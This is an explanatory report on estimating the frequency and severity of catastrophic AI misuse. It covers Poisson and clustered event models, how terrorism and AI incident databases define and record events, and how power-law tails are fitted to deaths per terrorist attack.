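# Heavy-tailed and clustered event models for catastrophic misuse of AI

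## What it means to assume that catastrophes follow a Poisson process

People can misuse AI systems to do harm on a very large scale, for example by getting help with a biological weapon or an attack on a power grid. Governments, insurers and AI developers want to know how often to expect such a catastrophe, defined as an event that causes at least a stated number of deaths or amount of financial loss. They have very few cases to count, so they rely on a statistical model with one part for frequency (how often events happen) and another for severity (how large each event is, usually in deaths).

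The usual model for the frequency of catastrophes is a Poisson process, in which events arrive independently of one another and, in the simplest version, at a constant average rate. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell et al., 2025), for instance, starts its analysis of losses from frontier AI with a Poisson process for the events and an independent random loss for each one.

Research on terrorism has found that a few attacks account for a large share of the deaths, and that attacks tend to come in bursts. Only the bursts are evidence against a Poisson process, though people often treat the two findings as a single objection.

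### The chance of at least one event

A Poisson process with a constant rate has one parameter, λ, the average number of events per year. In a very short time h, the chance of one event is about λh and the chance of two or more is negligible. The number of events in one period does not change the chance of events in any separate period. The lecture notes *The Poisson Process* derive the usual formulas from these properties by dividing time into small pieces, and the same method gives the chance of at least one event in T years.

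Cut the T years into m equal slices. Each slice passes without an event with probability of about 1 − λT/m. The slices are independent, so the chance that all of them pass without an event is (1 − λT/m) multiplied by itself m times. As the slices get thinner, this product approaches exp(−λT). The chance of at least one event is therefore

1 − exp(−λT).

Take a rate of 1% a year, so λ = 0.01, and a period of ten years. The formula gives 1 − exp(−0.1), or 9.5%. Simple addition would give 10%, but 10% (that is, 0.1) is the average *number* of events in a decade. A decade with two catastrophes counts twice in that average and only once in the chance of having any. The gap is tiny here and grows with time: over a century the formula gives 63%, where addition would give certainty. (Strictly, a *probability* of 1% in each year corresponds to a rate very slightly above 0.01, and to 9.6% in ten years.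 For rare events the difference hardly matters. For common ones it does, since a 50% chance each year means a rate of 0.69.)

The waits between events follow an exponential distribution with an average of 1/λ, here 100 years, although half of the waits are shorter than 69 years. This distribution is memoryless, meaning that the time already waited does not affect the time remaining. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Poisson (the perfect arrival process)* (2011) illustrates this with a checkout line. If service times are exponential and the customer in front has already taken fifteen minutes, the remaining time has the same distribution as when service began. Likewise, thirty years without a catastrophe neither raise nor lower the chance of one in the next decade, which stays at 9.5%.

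### Four assumptions

A forecaster who calculates the probability of at least one catastrophe in time T as 1 − exp(−λT), and then attaches a distribution of death tolls, usually makes four assumptions, any one of which can fail while the others hold.

One assumption is that the rate is constant. Clauset and Woodard (2013), in *Estimating the Historical and Future Probabilities of Large Terrorist Events*, call this a "strong assumption". In their data, the number of deadly terrorist attacks worldwide rose from 180 in 1999 to 3,555 in 2006, largely because of the conflicts in Iraq and Afghanistan. For AI misuse, exposure is also changing, including the number of people with access to a capable model. This is the easiest failure to repair. If the forecaster can specify in advance how the rate will change, the process is still Poisson, and the total rate over the period replaces λT in the formula.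 Laub, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Hawkes Models And Their Applications*, state that a process is Poisson if and only if its accumulated rate is a non-random function of time, so a process whose rate changes unpredictably is not Poisson.

Independence means that the number of events in one period does not help predict the number in another. An attack breaks this assumption if it inspires imitators, or if it provokes a crackdown that makes the next attack less likely. Laub, Taimre and Pollett (2015), in *Hawkes Processes*, illustrate the second effect with speeding tickets, guessing that a driver who has just received one takes more care for a while.

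The Poisson formula also assumes that the forecaster knows the rate exactly, an assumption actuaries often drop. *On the approximation of posterior laws in compound loss models* (2026) treats the yearly rate of insurance claims as an unknown quantity with its own probability distribution, so the counts are Poisson only once the rate is given. Even if events arrive without memory, a forecaster who is unsure of the rate should lower their estimate of it after a quiet decade, because quiet decades are more common when the rate is low. Averaging the formula over the plausible rates also gives a somewhat lower chance of at least one event than putting the average rate into it.

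The last assumption is that each event's severity is drawn independently from the same distribution. The terrorism record roughly fits this assumption, though it does not fit a constant rate. While the yearly number of attacks rose twentyfold, the fraction that killed ten or more people stayed at about 8%. Clauset and Woodard still think it would be foolish to believe the assumption in a strong sense. They defend it for the whole world over decades, but not for a single conflict or for the very long run. It is harder to defend for AI misuse, because if more capable models enable attacks that earlier ones did not, later events come from a different distribution.

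### Heavy tails and Poisson timing

A distribution has a heavy tail if large values are far more common than an exponential distribution would allow. The standard example is the power law, in which the density at size x is proportional to x^(−α), so the probability of exceeding x falls as x^(−(α−1)). A smaller tail exponent α means a heavier tail. The variance is infinite if α is 3 or less, and the mean is also infinite if α is 2 or less, in which case the average of a sample never converges as events are added. According to *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019), if the heights of Americans followed a power law with the same average as today, 180 million of them would be 17 centimetres tall and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building.

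A Poisson process can produce events like these, because it describes only when events occur. Their sizes come from a separate distribution, which can have a heavy tail.

A marked point process describes both the timing and the size of events. Each event has a time and a "mark", which is another feature such as the number of deaths. Reinhart (2017), in *A Review of Self-Exciting Spatio-Temporal Point Processes and Their Applications*, writes the rate of events of a given size at a given time as the rate of events of any size at that time, multiplied by the density of that size given the time. A forecaster can choose each factor separately. Insurance mathematicians have long combined Poisson times with heavy-tailed sizes, and *Hidden regular variation for point processes and the single/multiple large point heuristic* (2021) treats that combination as the simplest example from risk theory.

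Each event can be plotted as a point, with time on one axis and severity on the other. *Spatial Process Generation* (2013) gives a theorem that if these points form a Poisson process on the plane, then their times alone form a Poisson process and their severities behave as marks. The same is true of the points above any horizontal line. Catastrophes, defined as events above a chosen severity, therefore arrive as a Poisson process. Their rate is the rate of all events multiplied by the probability that an event is that severe.

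Suppose, using invented numbers, that ten events a year kill at least ten people, and that their sizes follow a power law with α = 2.5 from ten deaths upward. The chance that such an event kills 1,000 or more is 100 to the power −1.5, or one in a thousand. Catastrophes that kill at least 1,000 people then arrive at a rate of 0.01 a year, the same rate as in the earlier example. If we keep the Poisson timing but replace the power law with an exponential distribution that starts at the same ten deaths and has the same average of 30, the chance that an event kills 1,000 or more drops to about 3 × 10⁻²².

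Wars are the best real example of events with Poisson timing and heavy-tailed sizes. Lewis Fry Richardson argued in the mid-twentieth century that wars begin as a Poisson process and that their sizes follow a power law. Clauset tested both claims on the 95 interstate wars that began between 1823 and 2003, with recorded battle deaths ranging from 1,000 to more than 16 million. Above about 7,000 deaths, the sizes fit a power law with α = 1.53, which implies an infinite mean. The gaps between the starts of wars averaged 1.91 years and fit a Poisson process. Neither test rejected Richardson's model, but they don't confirm it, because 95 wars are too few to rule out other models.

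A run of very large events, or a long absence of them, is poor evidence that events cluster in time, because both can arise by chance. In the same data, ten large wars (more than about 26,600 battle deaths) began between 1914 and 1939, and only five between 1940 and 2003. Clauset simulated alternative histories by keeping the historical starting dates and giving each war a size drawn at random from the historical sizes. A stretch at least as violent as 1914–1939 appeared in 11% of these histories, and a stretch at least as peaceful as the one after 1940 appeared in 62%.

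### Why Poisson is the default, and when the justification fails

Modelers assume a Poisson process partly for convenience. If the rate is constant, the process has only one parameter, and someone with hardly any data can seldom justify estimates of more.

A better reason to assume a Poisson process is that if an event can happen in many ways, each very unlikely and independent of the rest, the total number of events approximately follows a Poisson distribution. These ways need not be equally likely. Guttorp and Thorarinsdottir (2012), in *What happened to discrete chaos*, credit the Swedish actuary Filip Lundberg with inventing the process mathematically. In 1903 he modelled an insurer's total risk as the sum of many small, independent risks, each with a small chance of requiring a payment at any moment. If a million users of an AI model have an average chance of one in a hundred million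 of causing a catastrophe in a given year, catastrophes occur at a rate of 0.01 a year, and a forecaster can calculate this rate without knowing which users are dangerous.

Pooling can hide irregular timing. *Testing the Power-Law Hypothesis of the Inter-Conflict Interval* (2023) finds that the gaps between successive conflicts of the same two states follow a power law. A Poisson process with a constant rate would not produce this heavy tail in waiting times, though it is compatible with a heavy tail in severity. But when the study pools conflicts worldwide within each era, the gaps look exponential, much as Richardson thought. One would expect this when many sparse, roughly independent streams of events are combined.

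The argument works only if the chances are many, small and independent. If one group or state accounts for most of the risk, the total depends mainly on how that one actor behaves, not on an average over many. Independence can also fail because many chances depend on the same thing. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) considers the failure of an AI model on which many firms rely, and concludes that the independence of losses "fails sharply" because the failure hits all the model's users at once. That case is an accident, but misuse can be linked in a similar way. A newly found way around a popular model's safeguards raises the chance of harm from all its ill-intentioned users together. One event can also change the chance of the next. The statistician William Gosset recognized this problem in 1907 when he counted yeast cells under a microscope. His Poisson formula ignored any "interference"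 between the cells, an omission he thought harmless as long as the cells were sparse.

### Two ways for events to cluster

The dispersion index, the variance of the event counts divided by their mean, is a simple measure of clustering. It is 1 for a Poisson process with a constant rate and above 1 when events cluster, because some periods then have many events and others have few or none.

In a self-exciting process, or Hawkes process, each event temporarily raises the rate of further events. The standard examples are earthquakes, which set off aftershocks, and gang killings, which set off reprisals. Some events arise at a constant background rate. Each event, whatever its origin, directly triggers n more on average, where n is the branching ratio. Those events can trigger others, so one background event eventually leads to n/(1−n) more on average. When n = 0.5, that is one extra event for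 each background event, so the long-run rate is twice the background rate. When n is 1 or more, the expected number of triggered events is infinite. The mean and variance that Laub, Taimre and Pollett give for counts over long periods imply a dispersion index of 1/(1−n)², or 4 when n = 0.5.

In a shared-cause process, or Cox process, no event triggers another. An outside factor, such as a war or the release of a new tool, changes the rate, and events cluster when the rate is high. Given the rate, events still follow a Poisson process. The dispersion index is 1 plus the ratio of the expected count's variance to its mean. If quiet years have an expected count of 1 and bad years an expected count of 3, and the two are equally common, the index for yearly counts is 1.5. A self-exciting process with a branching ratio of about 0.18 has the same index, provided the triggering ends within much less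 than a year. The index can therefore be used to detect clustering but not to identify its cause. The cause matters for prevention, because stopping one attack also prevents its imitations in a self-exciting process but does not change the rate of other attacks in a shared-cause process.

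## Deciding what counts as an event and finding the records

A dispersion index above 1 can mean that attacks trigger one another or share a cause, but it can also result from how someone compiled the list of events. So before fitting a model, a forecaster has to decide what counts as an event and find out why the available records include some events and miss others.

### Choosing the events

Severity has to be measured in some unit, such as deaths or money. Deaths work well for bombings and biological weapons, and they allow comparison with the long record of terrorism. A forecaster who counts deaths has to say whether the attackers are included and how long after an attack a death still counts. Money works better for attacks on banks or power grids, which may kill few people directly, but past losses have to be adjusted for inflation, or the number of events above the threshold will rise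 with prices.

Raising the threshold for what counts as an event makes the records more relevant to catastrophes but leaves fewer of them. In the previous section's invented example, ten events a year kill at least ten people, and one event a century kills at least 1,000. Ten years of records would contain about 100 events at the lower threshold and probably none at the higher one. Modelers therefore usually fit a distribution to the smaller events and extrapolate, which works only if the large events come from the same distribution.

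The number of events also depends on how attacks are grouped. On September 11, 2001, hijackers crashed four airliners and killed about 2,750 people in New York, 184 at the Pentagon and 40 in Pennsylvania. With a threshold of 100 deaths, that day had one event if attacks planned together count as one, two if each place counts separately, and three if each aircraft does. Grouping also changes the largest severity, because only the first rule puts all the deaths, nearly 3,000, in one event.

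Counting coordinated attacks as separate events also creates clusters. Suppose that terrorist operations follow a Poisson process, and that nine in ten consist of a single attack while one in ten consists of four attacks on the same day. The dispersion index is 1 if a forecaster counts operations, but about 1.9 if the forecaster counts attacks (the average squared number of attacks per operation divided by the average number, or 2.5/1.3). The higher index is not a sign of imitation, because the operations occur independently. For a study of timing, it is therefore better to count attacks planned together as one event.

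A failed plot kills nobody, so it is not a catastrophe at any threshold, but counting failed plots helps to estimate how often catastrophes happen. The rate of catastrophes is the rate of attempts multiplied by the chance that an attempt becomes one. Attempts are hard to count because governments keep some foiled plots secret and find more when they look harder. Failed plots belong in a separate list, with a note of how far each one got.

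The hardest term to define is "AI-enabled". It can mean loosely that the attackers used AI at some point, or strictly that the attack would not have happened, or would not have reached the threshold, without AI. Events are easier to count under the loose definition, but the count will rise as more attackers use AI, even if AI makes no difference to the attacks.

The strict count is closer to what governments and insurers want to know, but it requires judging what the attackers would have done without AI. A forecaster can sometimes estimate this count without identifying the individual attacks. If AI raises an attempt's chance of success from 10% to 15%, and never causes an attempt to fail, then a third of the successes depended on it, though no one can tell which ones. Since the two counts measure different things, a forecaster should report both where possible.

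### Terrorism databases

The best-known record is the Global Terrorism Database (GTD), which START, a research consortium at the University of Maryland, compiles from public reports. Its file for 1970 to 2019 lists more than 200,000 attacks. The database treats attacks at different times or places as separate incidents, so the September 11 attacks appear as four. START can refer exceptionally difficult cases to an advisory board.

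Changes in collection methods and lost records can look like changes in terrorism. The Pinkerton security company began the collection, and later teams took over with different methods, so a jump in the yearly count may reflect a change of collectors. The early collectors also lost most of the records for 1993, so treating the surviving records as complete would create a false lull in that year.

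Funding for the GTD has been unreliable. According to the database's manager, Erin Miller, the US State Department paid most of the costs from 2012 until its contract ended in May 2018. Collection stopped for several months in 2020, until the German and British foreign ministries paid for data on the first half of that year. In March 2025 the Trump administration cancelled nearly $20 million for 24 violence-prevention projects, including a new START database of attacks in the United States, according to the university's student newspaper, The Diamondback (2025). START has kept that database going, publishing figures for 2025 (42 deaths, up from 10 the year before), and now sells the data to academics. The GTD was still the consortium's most-accessed dataset in 2025, according to START (2025). But the 1970–2019 file predates capable chatbots, so it can only show how terrorism behaved before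 them.

TerrorismTracker, a commercial database from the risk-intelligence company Dragonfly, is an alternative for recent years. It covers publicly reported incidents since January 2007. The Institute for Economics & Peace, which uses it for the *Global Terrorism Index 2026* (2026), puts its size at over 66,000 incidents. A forecaster cannot simply add these records to the end of the GTD, because the two databases have different inclusion rules and the switch between them could look like a sudden change in the rate of incidents.

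Clauset and Woodard, whose counts appeared in the previous section, used a third source, the RAND-MIPT database, which the RAND Corporation built with the Memorial Institute for the Prevention of Terrorism. Their version covers 1968 to 2007. Until 1998 the database included only international attacks, such as those by foreigners or on foreign targets. It then added domestic attacks, and this change caused part of the rise in recorded events at that point.

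Databases of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents come closer to the catastrophes that people fear from AI, but they record very few deaths. START's database, POICN, covers non-state actors and includes plots and attempts to acquire materials as well as attacks, so the number of events depends heavily on which stages a forecaster counts. The best-known attack, Aum Shinrikyo's 1995 release of nerve gas on the Tokyo subway, injured thousands of people but killed only about 13. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Terrorists and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2026) concludes that terrorists after 2001 only experimented with crude weapons of low lethality. It also argues that AI and synthetic biology will probably let terrorists create pathogens in ways that earlier militants could not. If so, past incidents are a poor guide to how severe future ones will be.

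### Databases of AI incidents

Two public collections cover harm from AI more broadly. The AI Incident Database is a crowdsourced archive that relies on media reports, and the OECD runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. Their entries range from misinformation and fraud to failures of self-driving cars. Few entries resemble a mass-casualty attack, but researchers can use both collections to learn how reporting distorts a count.

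A raw count of AI incidents mixes the rate of harm per unit of use, the amount of use, and the chance that someone notices and reports the harm. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of this problem. It uses the October 2025 version of the AI Incident Database, which held 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports about them. The study borrows corrections from epidemiologists, who face a similar problem when they count cases of a disease.

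The team first corrected for reporting delay by estimating how long incidents take to enter the record and scaling up the counts for recent months to allow for incidents not yet reported. Next, they adjusted for exposure. They used miles driven for self-driving cars. They had no such measure for deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video), so they used the number of people who had bookmarked eight open-source deepfake tools on the software site GitHub, and halved the weight of each bookmark every two years. To allow for media attention, they added Google searches for "deepfake" to their model. Finally, they sorted the months into phases like those of an epidemic, from no known incidents through rapid expansion to a harm that is rare and under control.

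Self-driving cars allowed a test of the method because California requires companies testing them on public roads to report every collision within ten days and their total mileage once a year. The AI Incident Database had 75 incidents involving such cars between July 2014 and February 2025, with 565 media reports. From 2019 onward, its monthly counts correlated only weakly (0.12, where 1 is perfect agreement) with the state's collision counts. Shifting one series by up to six months raised the correlation to at most 0.20, which was not statistically significant, so a simple lag does not explain the mismatch. The phases inferred from the two sources agreed in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance.

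In October 2023, Cruise suspended its self-driving cars after one of them dragged a pedestrian. Its collisions in the state record fell from between six and eight a month to almost none, but the monthly average in the AI Incident Database was higher over the next six months than over the previous six because the story drew so much coverage.

From December 2020 to November 2024, there were 39 incidents over 23.4 million autonomous miles, or 1.67 per million miles. Incidents per mile declined slightly while the raw count stayed flat. The decline was not statistically significant (p = 0.27), and the incidents came from several places while the mileage covered only California. The study interprets the decline as a sign that the count is driven by growing use rather than growing danger, but the data are also compatible with no change in the rate per mile.

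The database's severity ratings are even weaker. None of the 75 incidents is rated "severe", although they include the fatal crashes of a Tesla in 2016 and an Uber test car in 2018. The rating seems to measure an incident's effect on national security or society, not physical harm, so a forecaster who fitted a severity distribution to it would learn almost nothing about deaths.

Abraham and colleagues conclude that statistical corrections alone cannot establish the phase of a risk, and that experts should decide, using the statistics as one input. To illustrate this, they read the incident reports themselves and identified Waymo's arrival in California and Cruise's arrival and departure. The demonstration is reasonable, but it doesn't test whether independent experts would reach the same answer.

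### How reporting creates false clusters

In the appendices to the same study, Abraham and colleagues assigned each self-driving-car incident to the month in which it happened. The monthly counts had a mean of 0.62 and a variance of 0.75, so the dispersion index (variance divided by mean) was about 1.2. A Poisson model fitted almost as well as one that allows for extra variation. A Poisson process observed for the same 128 months would usually give an index between about 0.75 and 1.25. The counts are compatible with independent incidents, but mild clustering would be easy to miss in a sample this small.

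Elsewhere the study reports a variance 12 to 14 times the mean for both self-driving cars and deepfakes, and calls this a severe violation of the Poisson assumption. The larger figure apparently comes from counting media reports by month. The 75 incidents averaged 7.5 reports each. If incidents followed a Poisson process and all the reports on an incident appeared in the same month, the formula used above for coordinated attacks would give a variance-to-mean ratio of at least 7.5. Some incidents attract far more coverage than others, and a standard deviation of six or seven reports per incident would raise the ratio to between 12 and 14. A self-exciting model fitted to such a series would mostly measure how journalists follow one another's stories.

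Even when each incident counts only once, reporting delays can make the most recent months look quiet, which someone could mistake for a fall in risk. For self-driving cars, the average delay between an incident and a report was 170 days. The fitted distribution of delays has a median of only about 17 days, so a minority of very late reports accounts for most of the average.

Reporting delays create clusters when many incidents share a reporting date, which can happen when an editor enters a backlog in one week or a famous case sends journalists looking for older ones. In a list of report dates, such a cluster looks the same as a burst of attacks. If each incident has its own independent delay, the delays do not create clusters, because a Poisson process remains Poisson when its events move by independent random amounts.

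Better dating does not remove all clustering. After 2021, the study's 296 deepfake incidents had a median delay of one day. Even after adjustment for the availability of deepfake tools, their counts varied 1.85 times as much as a Poisson model predicts. The team attributes this to the "viral" nature of deepfakes and mentions the fake images of Taylor Swift in January 2024. The clustering could mean that more people made deepfakes or that more people reported them, and the counts do not separate the two.

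The measure of exposure can matter just as much. Deepfake incidents peaked at 13.2 a month between February and September 2025, but the risk adjusted for exposure was close to its long-run average because bookmarks of deepfake tools had grown so much. Nobody has shown that bookmarks are a good measure of use, so it is unclear whether deepfakes had become less risky in that period.

### Known use of AI by violent groups

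Companies that run AI models can see misuse that never reaches the news. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, published in September 2026 by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It describes six cases involving conventional weapons (three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen) and five involving biological research. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists in the biological cases intended harm.

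The Yemeni case shows how much a count depends on definitions. A group in northern Yemen used Claude to help write guidance software for rockets and missiles, and test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success. The case counts as an event if failed attempts are included, but not if the threshold is one death. The group clearly used AI, but it is harder to say whether it needed AI. Anthropic reports that Claude replaced human software engineers, but also that the weapons developers the company caught already had relevant expertise and hardware.

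Nobody could estimate an event rate from such reports. Anthropic chose the cases as the "most notable and novel" and says they are not typical. The dates also depend on when the company investigated. In four of the five biological cases, it either detected the activity or banned the accounts in May 2026, although some of the research had been going on for weeks or longer. Using those dates as event times would therefore produce a cluster in May. Anthropic can also observe only the use of its own models, and at least one of the weapons developers ran another model on the developer's own network.

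The larger numbers available count accounts rather than attacks. In a separate analysis, Anthropic examined 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. One group may have many accounts. For example, Anthropic linked nine accounts to a Russian team that was building a swarm of attack drones, and the team had used eight of those accounts only for ordinary freelance work.

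Fieldwork can reach groups that no company has identified. Antonia Juelich, a researcher at the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy, conducted 57 interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* summarizes the results. Former members of both main factions described using chatbots for help with weapons, tactics and reviews of past attacks. Foreign operatives linked to Islamic State trained selected commanders between 2023 and 2025, and both factions set up specialist AI units.

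The evidence relies on interviewees' memories. ADF Magazine reports that they were last involved with the groups in 2024, more than a year before their accounts became public. Sources also disagree about when the interviews took place. Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) places them in 2023 and 2024, with some in 2025, whereas Juelich (2026), in *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, gives summer 2025 and early 2026. Her own dates are presumably right, but forecasters need more precise evidence to date a group's adoption of AI.

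The interviews are more informative about exposure and independence. Ordinary fighters generally could not use the tools themselves and passed their questions to commanders or specialists. A few accounts could therefore serve a whole armed group, which makes the number of users a poor measure of exposure. The training is also a reason to doubt that groups adopt AI independently. If the same network teaches several groups, their attacks may become more frequent or deadlier at about the same time, as in a shared-cause process.

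None of this evidence gives a count of AI-enabled attacks. Boko Haram has probably carried out several in the loose sense, since former members describe AI as a routine part of operations, but the study establishes none in the strict sense. According to HSToday, the study does not measure how much AI improved the group's capabilities or claim that any attack would have been impossible without it.

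## Fitting the distribution of deaths per attack

There is no usable count of AI-enabled attacks, so forecasters have to use a severity distribution fitted to terrorism databases. Aaron Clauset and several co-authors developed the usual fitting method. The details of the fit matter because researchers using the same records have estimated the probability of an attack as large as September 11 at anywhere from almost zero to more than half.

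### Why a straight line is not enough

In a power law, the logarithm of the density equals a constant minus α times the logarithm of the size. A power law is therefore a straight line with slope −α on a log-log plot, a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes. Since Vilfredo Pareto's work on wealth in the late nineteenth century, researchers have often estimated α by plotting their data this way and measuring the slope of the best-fitting line.

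Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, showed that fitting a straight line on log-log axes can give a badly wrong estimate of a power law's exponent, α. They generated 10,000 whole numbers from a power law with α = 2.5, and a line fitted to the histogram gave an estimate of 1.5. The calculated standard error was only 0.1, a tenth of the actual error. Lines fitted to the cumulative distribution gave closer estimates, 2.37 and 2.57, but these were still off by several times their standard errors.

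Even a very straight line on a log-log plot is weak evidence of a power law. The same three researchers drew 100 values each from a power law, a log-normal distribution and an exponential distribution, and all three samples looked roughly straight on such a plot. Terrorism databases contain few very deadly attacks, so a plot of those attacks could easily be misleading.

### The fitting procedure

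Suppose for now that we know the tail threshold x_min, and that m attacks killed at least that many people. Call their death tolls x_1 to x_m. The maximum-likelihood estimate of α is the value that makes these tolls most probable. Leaving out terms without α, the logarithm of their joint probability is m ln(α − 1) − α Σ ln(x_i/x_min). It peaks where m/(α − 1) equals Σ ln(x_i/x_min), so the estimate is

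α = 1 + m / Σ ln(x_i/x_min).

Suppose five invented attacks killed 10, 12, 15, 25 and 80 people, and x_min is 10. Dividing each count by x_min gives 1, 1.2, 1.5, 2.5 and 8, whose natural logarithms add up to 3.58, so α is 1 + 5/3.58, or 2.4. The standard error is about (α − 1)/√m, here 0.6, which is far too large for the estimate to be useful. If the last attack had killed 800 people instead of 80, α would be 1.85 and the fitted distribution would have an infinite mean. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman suggest having at least 50 values in the tail. Because deaths are whole numbers, the exact estimate needs a computer, but replacing x_min with x_min − ½ in the formula comes within about 1% of it when x_min is 6 or more.

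x_min usually has to be estimated from the data. Setting it too low biases α by including small attacks that don't follow the power law, while setting it too high discards good data. The procedure tries each possible threshold, estimates α, and compares the cumulative distribution of the observed tail with that of the fitted power law. It then chooses as x_min the threshold with the smallest Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which is the largest vertical gap between the two curves.

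Even the best-fitting power law may fit badly, so the forecaster tests it by simulating a few thousand datasets of the same size as the real one, drawing values above x_min from the fitted power law and values below it from the real small attacks. The forecaster then fits a power law to each simulated dataset, estimating x_min afresh, and computes the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance between the dataset and its fit. The p-value is the share of simulated datasets with a larger distance than the real data. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman reject the power law if p is 0.1 or less. A high p-value does not confirm the power law, especially in a small sample. In their tests with 100 values or fewer, the average p-value stayed above 0.1 even when the data came from a log-normal or exponential distribution.

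The next step is therefore to fit other distributions to the same tail. In a log-normal distribution, the logarithm of severity follows a bell curve. In a stretched exponential distribution, the chance of exceeding x falls as exp(−λx^β), and the tail is heavy if β is below 1. Both eventually fall faster than any power law, but they can resemble one over the range of the data. To compare the power law with an alternative, the forecaster divides each attack's probability under the power law by its probability under the alternative, then adds up the logarithms of these ratios. The power law fits better if the total is positive, and the alternative does if it is negative. A further test shows whether the total is far enough from zero to rule out chance. If it isn't, there isn't enough data to choose between the two.

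The bootstrap measures how much the estimated probability depends on which attacks happened to occur. The forecaster draws attacks at random from the real dataset, with replacement, to make a new dataset of the same size, so some attacks appear several times and others not at all. After repeating the whole fit on thousands of such datasets, the forecaster can average the resulting probabilities and report the range that contains the middle 90%.

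### What the terrorism record shows

*On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events* (Clauset, Young and Gleditsch, 2007) applied an early version of this method to the RAND-MIPT database, which held 9,101 deadly attacks between 1968 and June 2006, averaging 4.35 deaths each. The deadliest was the September 11 attack on New York, with 2,749 deaths (the database lists the Pentagon and Pennsylvania attacks separately). The paper estimates α at 2.38 (standard error 0.06) for the 547 attacks that killed 12 or more people. An exponent of this size implies a finite mean and an infinite variance.

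They also fitted subsets of the data, this time counting deaths and injuries together. The tail was heavier in the mostly rich countries of the OECD (α = 2.02) than elsewhere (2.51). Among types of weapon, α ranged from 1.5 for chemical and biological weapons to 2.6 for knives. The figure for chemical and biological weapons is the most relevant to fears about AI, but it comes from 19 attacks, and the largest, the Tokyo subway attack, has a casualty count that the paper calls erroneously high.

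The exponent also depends on the database's coverage. In fits to successive two-year periods, α was around 2 until 1998 and around 2.5 afterwards. The paper suggests that the lack of domestic attacks in the earlier records made large attacks look more common than they were.

The attack data are good evidence that the tail is heavy, but they leave its exact shape uncertain. Clauset, Young and Gleditsch rejected the log-normal distribution, but Clauset, Shalizi and Newman later compared the distributions directly on the same 9,101 attacks and found that the log-normal fitted very slightly better than the power law, a difference well within chance (p = 0.78). They also could not separate the power law from the stretched exponential (p = 0.44), though they could reject an ordinary exponential distribution (p = 0.01).

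Clauset and Woodard then asked how likely it was that at least one attack between 1968 and 2007 would kill 2,749 people or more. Their data contained 13,274 deadly attacks, and they removed September 11 so that it could not affect its own estimated probability. The next largest attack, a set of truck bombings in Sinjar, Iraq, in August 2007, killed about 500 people. They estimated α at 2.4 ± 0.1 for attacks that killed at least ten people, and the goodness-of-fit test did not reject the power law (p = 0.40).

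A hand calculation comes close to the paper's main result. Of the 13,274 attacks, 994 (7.5%) killed at least ten people. Under the power law, the chance that an attack in this group kills 2,749 or more is 274.9 to the power −1.4, or 0.000385. Multiplying by 7.5% gives 0.000029 for any deadly attack, slightly above the bootstrap average of 0.000027. Over 13,274 attacks, the bootstrap average gives an expected 0.36 attacks of at least this size, and the chance of at least one is 1 − exp(−0.36), or 30%. With the log-normal's chance of 0.000009 per attack, the expected number is 0.12 and the chance of at least one is 11%.

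| Tail model | Chance per deadly attack | Chance of at least one, 1968–2007 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law, x_min estimated | 0.000035 | 35% | 18–67% |
| Power law, x_min = 10 | 0.000027 | 30% | 20–41% |
| Stretched exponential, x_min = 10 | 0.000016 | 19% | 12–27% |
| Log-normal, x_min = 10 | 0.000009 | 11% | 6–17% |

The interval is widest when the procedure estimates x_min. About half of the bootstrap datasets gave an x_min of 9 or 10, but 15% gave 4 or 5, and in those the average α was 2.21, which implies a much heavier tail.

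A poor choice of threshold can also make the estimate too low. A 2009 report by JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, put the chance at 23% by applying a single power law to all deadly attacks. Clauset and Woodard repeated the calculation with better inputs and got 18%. They also found that this power law, with α = 2.4 and a threshold of one death, predicts that only 4% of deadly attacks kill ten or more people, when 7.5% actually did.

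Clauset and Woodard conclude from the 11–35% range that September 11 was not a statistical outlier, which they define as an event with a probability below about 1%. The conclusion is fairly safe within their framework, but the range understates how much the estimate depends on the analyst's choices. For attacks in OECD countries alone, they estimated a probability of 3% with an estimated threshold and 23% with a threshold of ten deaths. Separate fits for each type of weapon gave a combined probability of 56%.

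They also tried the Global Terrorism Database, which had 38,255 deadly attacks for 1970–2007, nearly three times as many as RAND-MIPT. The estimate of α was 2.91 above 39 deaths, which means a lighter tail than in RAND-MIPT, but the estimated chance of an attack as large as September 11 was higher, at 53% (90% interval 12–85%). This was partly because many of the bootstrap fits had an α near 2.4. The power law failed their own test on this database (p < 0.1). They suggest that rounding is the cause, since too many reported death tolls are exactly 20, 100 or 200.

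### The dispute over the largest attacks

The *Annals of Applied Statistics* chose Clauset and Woodard's paper, "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events", for discussion at a statistics conference in Montreal (Paddock 2013). It also printed six comments on the paper by other researchers. The sharpest disagreement was about whether attacks that kill ten or twenty people are any guide to an attack that kills thousands.

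The smaller attacks dominate the fit. Of the 994 attacks in the tail, about 90% killed no more than 50 people. Because the formula for α uses logarithms, a single huge attack hardly changes it. Putting September 11 back among the 994 lowers α only from 2.40 to 2.39.

Reich and Porter (2013) refitted the data with a generalized Pareto distribution, which is more flexible than the power law and includes it as a special case. With a threshold of 10 deaths, they estimated the chance of an attack like September 11 at 8.9%. When they raised the threshold to 50, which left 102 attacks, the estimate fell to 1%. At 100 deaths, with 33 attacks left, it was practically zero, with a 90% interval whose upper end was 0.2%. A standard diagnostic plot suggested that a threshold of 10 was too low for this distribution and that 100 was high enough. Reich and Porter compared the problem to estimating extreme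 rainfall in the southern United States, which comes mostly from tropical storms, so records of ordinary thunderstorms are of little use for estimating it.

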